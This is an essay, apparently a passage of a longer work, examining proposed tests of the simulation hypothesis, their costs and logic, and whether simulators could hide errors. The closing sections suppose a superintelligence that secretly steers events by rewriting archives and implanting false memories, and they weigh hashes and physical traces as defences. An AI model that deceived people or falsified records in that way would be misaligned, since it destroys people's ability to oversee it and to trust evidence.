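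A strange measurement would not show that the world is simulated either. When Beane and colleagues wrote their paper, the measured magnetism of the muon, a heavy relative of the electron, differed from the theoretical prediction. A grid in space could have produced the difference, but it would have had to be thousands of times coarser than cosmic-ray observations allow. Theorists later revised the prediction, and most of the discrepancy disappeared. Even a cubic pattern in the cosmic rays would show only that space has a grid, which might exist without any computer.

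### Computing only what someone sees

A simulator could save far more computing power by leaving out whatever nobody is looking at. Scientific American's *Do We Live in a Simulation?* compares this to a video game that draws only the parts of a scene the player can see. *On testing the simulation theory* (Campbell, Owhadi and colleagues, 2017) proposes experiments to detect whether our world is simulated this way.

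Campbell and colleagues start from the experiment in which particles pass through two slits one at a time and gradually build up a striped pattern on a screen. If a detector registers which slit each particle used, the stripes disappear. Standard quantum theory attributes this to the particle's physical interaction with the detector, but Campbell and colleagues suggest it happens because the information is available to an observer. Their simplest test is to leave the detectors on but unplug the cables to the recording device. If they are right, the stripes should return, whereas standard theory says they should not.

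In another test, a computer stores the slit data on one USB drive and the screen data on a second. The experimenters make many such pairs and, before looking at anything, destroy half of the slit drives at random. Campbell and colleagues predict stripes only on the screen drives whose partners no longer exist. A similar experiment uses pairs of linked photons. The first hits the screen, and chance then decides whether the second leaves a record of the slit or has that record erased. They calculate that the probability of a record, given that the first photon landed at position $x$, would be

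$$P(\text{record}\mid x)\approx\frac{1}{1+2\cos^2(\pi x/a)},$$

where $a$ is the distance between stripes. A photon in the middle of a dark stripe would make a record certain, and one in the middle of a bright stripe would make it a one-in-three chance. On standard theory the probability is one half everywhere, so this test is a good one, because the two theories clearly disagree.

Their last proposal is weaker. An experimenter sees where the first photon lands and only then decides whether to keep the record. Suppose some region of the screen would receive 40% of the photons without stripes and 60% with them. She keeps the record if the photon lands in that region and erases it otherwise. If her later choice determined the pattern, the photon would land inside the region with probability 40% and outside it with probability 40%, which is impossible because the two must add up to 100%. The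 pattern therefore can't depend on her choice in this way. Campbell and colleagues say that a pattern without stripes every time would strongly suggest a simulation. But standard theory also predicts no stripes for linked photons, unless somebody sorts the hits by what happened to their partners, so this result wouldn't be evidence of a simulation.

Campbell and colleagues describe these experiments without having performed them. The tests assume that simulators want to save computing, that they do so at this point, and that the experimenters are like players whose minds lie outside the game. If people are themselves part of the computation, it is unclear why it should matter whether they look. A normal result would rule out only simulators who work this way. If the stripes returned, that would overturn the usual understanding of quantum theory, but some physicists once proposed that consciousness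 affects measurements, and they would have predicted the same result without a simulator.

Neukart and colleagues report a more general objection from Hossenfelder. She asks what program could recognize conscious beings, work out what they intend to look at, and fill in the details without a visible inconsistency. Weather, for example, is chaotic, so a program that ignores small details will get the large ones wrong. Climate scientists can replace the missing details with approximations only because they have real observations to check them against. This is a serious problem for simulating a planet with little computation, though simulators could avoid it by computing more detail.

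### What a simulation would cost

Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, asks whether anyone could pay. He takes the largest amount of information that physics allows in a region of space, then calculates the least energy needed to store it on a computer as cold as the microwave background. His estimates, converted to joules, are:

| What the computer simulates | Information | Energy to store it | Comparison |
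|---|---|---|---|
| The visible universe in full detail | $3.5\times10^{124}$ bits | $8.9\times10^{101}$ J | $3\times10^{30}$ times the energy in the visible universe |
| The Earth in full detail | $9.8\times10^{74}$ bits | about $3\times10^{52}$ J | The mass of a cluster of several hundred thousand stars, converted to energy |
| The Earth in less detail | $1.7\times10^{51}$ bits | $4.3\times10^{28}$ J | The Sun's output in two minutes |

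For the last row, Vazza uses the least detail he thinks experiments allow. Detectors have recorded neutrinos, particles that pass straight through the Earth, with energies of about $10^{17}$ electronvolts. Their wavelength is about a hundred-millionth of the width of a proton, and he argues that a simulation would need at least this resolution throughout the planet. An advanced civilization could store that much data, but *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* argues that even a black hole, which Vazza treats as the best possible computer, couldn't process it fast enough. He concludes that no universe with our physics could simulate ours.

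The neutrino argument is weaker than the arithmetic. Vazza grants that simulators could invent data for astronomers instead of simulating the stars. They could presumably invent neutrino data too, since physicists see only flashes in their detectors and don't observe the neutrinos passing through the planet. The figures for full detail also assume the most information the Earth could hold, which is far more than is needed to describe it. The Earth has about $10^{50}$ atoms, so even a thousand bits for each would come to only $10^{53}$ bits.

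A simulation of only people and their immediate surroundings would take much less computing. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* puts one human mind at between $10^{15}$ and $10^{20}$ operations a second, so eight billion minds would need at most about $10^{30}$. Vazza himself cites an estimate that a realistic computer the size of Jupiter could store $10^{47}$ bits. That would be over a billion bits for every atom in the bodies of ten billion people. *Astrophysical Constraints on the Simulation Hypothesis for This Universe from a Biological Point of View* also proposes a simulation that responds to events and observers, and claims that this would greatly reduce the computing required. Hossenfelder's question about consistency applies to this proposal too.

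The other assumption is that the simulators live under physical laws like ours. Edge and Brown (2026) replied to Vazza in the journal that published his paper. The accompanying essay, *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, accepts that a universe like ours couldn't simulate a similar one but says this misses the basic premise of the hypothesis. Vazza allows that a universe with very different physics might be able to. His calculation therefore rules out detailed simulations run from a universe like ours, but not simulations that need less computing power or simulators with more resources.

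### Whether a computer could run our physics

A more ambitious argument would rule out any simulator whose computers follow algorithms, however powerful those computers are. It rests on Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931. If a system of axioms is consistent, can express ordinary arithmetic and can be listed by a computer, some true statements in its language cannot be proved within it. Faizal, Krauss and colleagues argue in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025) that a complete theory of physics based on algorithms would be such a system. Some physical facts, perhaps about the inner states of black holes, would then be impossible to derive from it.

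Some researchers argue that nature must have a layer that no algorithm captures. A simulation runs an algorithm, so it would omit this layer, and they conclude that our universe can't be a simulation.

Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, answers that incompleteness limits what people can know about a system, not what the system can do. He compares this to Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. No algorithm can tell, for every starting pattern, whether it will die out. Any laptop can still run the game, because at each step it only has to apply the rules.

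This reply seems decisive against the argument as it stands. Faizal and colleagues list physical questions that no algorithm can answer in general, such as whether a quantum system has a gap between its lowest energy and the next. A simulator only has to work out what one particular system does next, which doesn't require answering the question for every possible system. Redden accepts that the argument would work if physicists showed that nature performs steps no algorithm can. Even then, it would exclude only simulators whose computers are limited to algorithms.

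Vidal and colleagues describe a more modest result of this kind. In 2017 Ringel and Kovrizhin showed that one quantum effect would be exponentially difficult to simulate on an ordinary computer. This is evidence against a simulation that runs on ordinary computers and must calculate the effect in full, but much weaker evidence against one that runs on quantum computers. If physicists instead found that states that are hard to compute never occur in nature, Vidal and colleagues think this might be a sign that the simulators have limited computing power.

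### Simulators who correct their mistakes

All these tests could fail for the simpler reason that the simulators hide their errors. In the 2003 paper that set out his simulation argument, Nick Bostrom remarked that simulators could edit the brains of anyone who had noticed an error, or go back a few seconds and rerun the simulation in a way that avoided it.

Editing is the riskier method. A physicist who sees an anomaly may have told a colleague, saved the data and published a paper, and the simulators would have to change all of these consistently. If they instead go back and rerun the simulation without the anomaly, they have no records or memories to change. Suppose half of all simulations would produce a noticeable error, but simulators remove 99% of such errors in one of these ways. Seeing no error then lowers the odds that we are in a simulation by only half a percent.

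Some simulators might want people to know they are in a simulation. Vidal and colleagues mention a proposal that a creator could have left a message in the microwave background, but a later study rebutted it. A clear message would be far better evidence of a simulation than a rounding error, but a superintelligence steering events in secret has no reason to send one.

Simulators could also steer events by rerunning any crisis that ends badly until it ends well. This would leave the same statistical evidence as a protector with no power over physics, because every crisis would end safely. To remove that evidence, the simulators would have to alter either the record of the crises or the other events from which people learn how dangerous a crisis normally is, and they could do both.

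### A doubt that undermines itself

Supposing that the records are false undermines any case for a steerer that rests on those records. For example, a historian might suspect a steerer because twenty dangerous crises ended safely. She finds no sign of intervention and concludes that the steerer must have altered the archives. But a steerer that can rewrite archives at will could also have invented the crises, so she can no longer use the records of them as evidence for a steerer.

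The same problem affects the Bayes factor. Sober's objection to design arguments is that we cannot say how probable the evidence would be under design without knowing the designer's aims. The objection also applies to an editor with unknown aims, who might prefer a reassuring history, a frightening one or a dull one. The problem is worse here because an investigator cannot rely on the observations either.

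Her argument shows only that she can't use the records as her reason for believing that somebody has falsified them all. They might still be false, and in that case she would have no way to find out.

*The Simulation Argument FAQ* includes a similar objection to the simulation argument itself, that it relies on facts about computers and physics that we may have learned inside a simulation. One reply is that if we are not in a simulation, our evidence about computers is good, and it suggests that advanced civilizations could run simulations. If our evidence is bad because we are in one, the simulation hypothesis is true anyway. This reply shows that the hypothesis isn't self-contradictory, but not that it is probable, since our evidence could be misleading for other reasons and the second case gives no estimate of how likely a simulation is.

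A better reply is that a simulation need not falsify the evidence of the people inside it. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* distinguishes simulations of a civilization's real past, of a possible civilization, and of a fantasy world. In an accurate simulation of the past, what people learn about computers would also be true outside it, so their evidence would still hold. In a fantasy world it might not. The objection is therefore strong only against arguments that rely on wholesale deception, not against the bare idea of a simulation.

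### An editor that can't change physics

A superintelligence inside the world could alter archives, but it could spread only limited falsehoods. Historians often show that somebody has tampered with a document without casting doubt on the evidence they use to show it. The Donation of Constantine supposedly recorded a Roman emperor giving the pope authority over western Europe. In 1440 Lorenzo Valla argued that it was a forgery, partly because its Latin belonged to a later period. He could make that argument because he had other Latin texts that the forger had not touched.

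A steerer must therefore find every independent trace of what it wants to hide. If it had a 90% chance of finding and convincingly altering each one, it would succeed with all of them about 12% of the time for twenty traces and about 0.5% of the time for fifty. Some traces are also much harder to reach than a database. The eruption of Tambora in 1815 left sulphate in the ice of both Greenland and Antarctica, so a machine hiding the eruption would have to alter both ice sheets as well as delete every written account.

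The events that matter most for steering often leave far fewer traces. If a superintelligence persuaded one officer to ignore an alarm, the only evidence might be a phone log and his memory. It could delete the log and alter the memory through suggestion. In a 1995 experiment, the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell led about a quarter of their 24 subjects to remember, at least partly, being lost in a shopping mall as children, though this had never happened. Giving thousands of witnesses the same false memory of a public event would be much harder.

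People can also make later edits to a record easier to detect. A *cryptographic hash* is a formula that turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, and for a good formula nobody knows how to make a second file with the same fingerprint. In 1995 the company Surety began printing fingerprints of its customers' records in the *New York Times*. To alter one of those records unnoticed, someone would have to either break the formula or also alter paper copies of the newspaper in libraries around the world. The method protects a record only from the day its fingerprint appears, and it can't show that the record was true.

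These defences depend on people having some evidence that a superintelligence doesn't control. If it ran the archives, the news, the laboratory instruments and the screens on which people checked the fingerprints, it could deceive them almost as thoroughly as a simulator could. People could still take an old newspaper from a shelf and slowly work out a fingerprint by hand. People in a simulation couldn't rely on this check, because the simulators would control the newspaper too.
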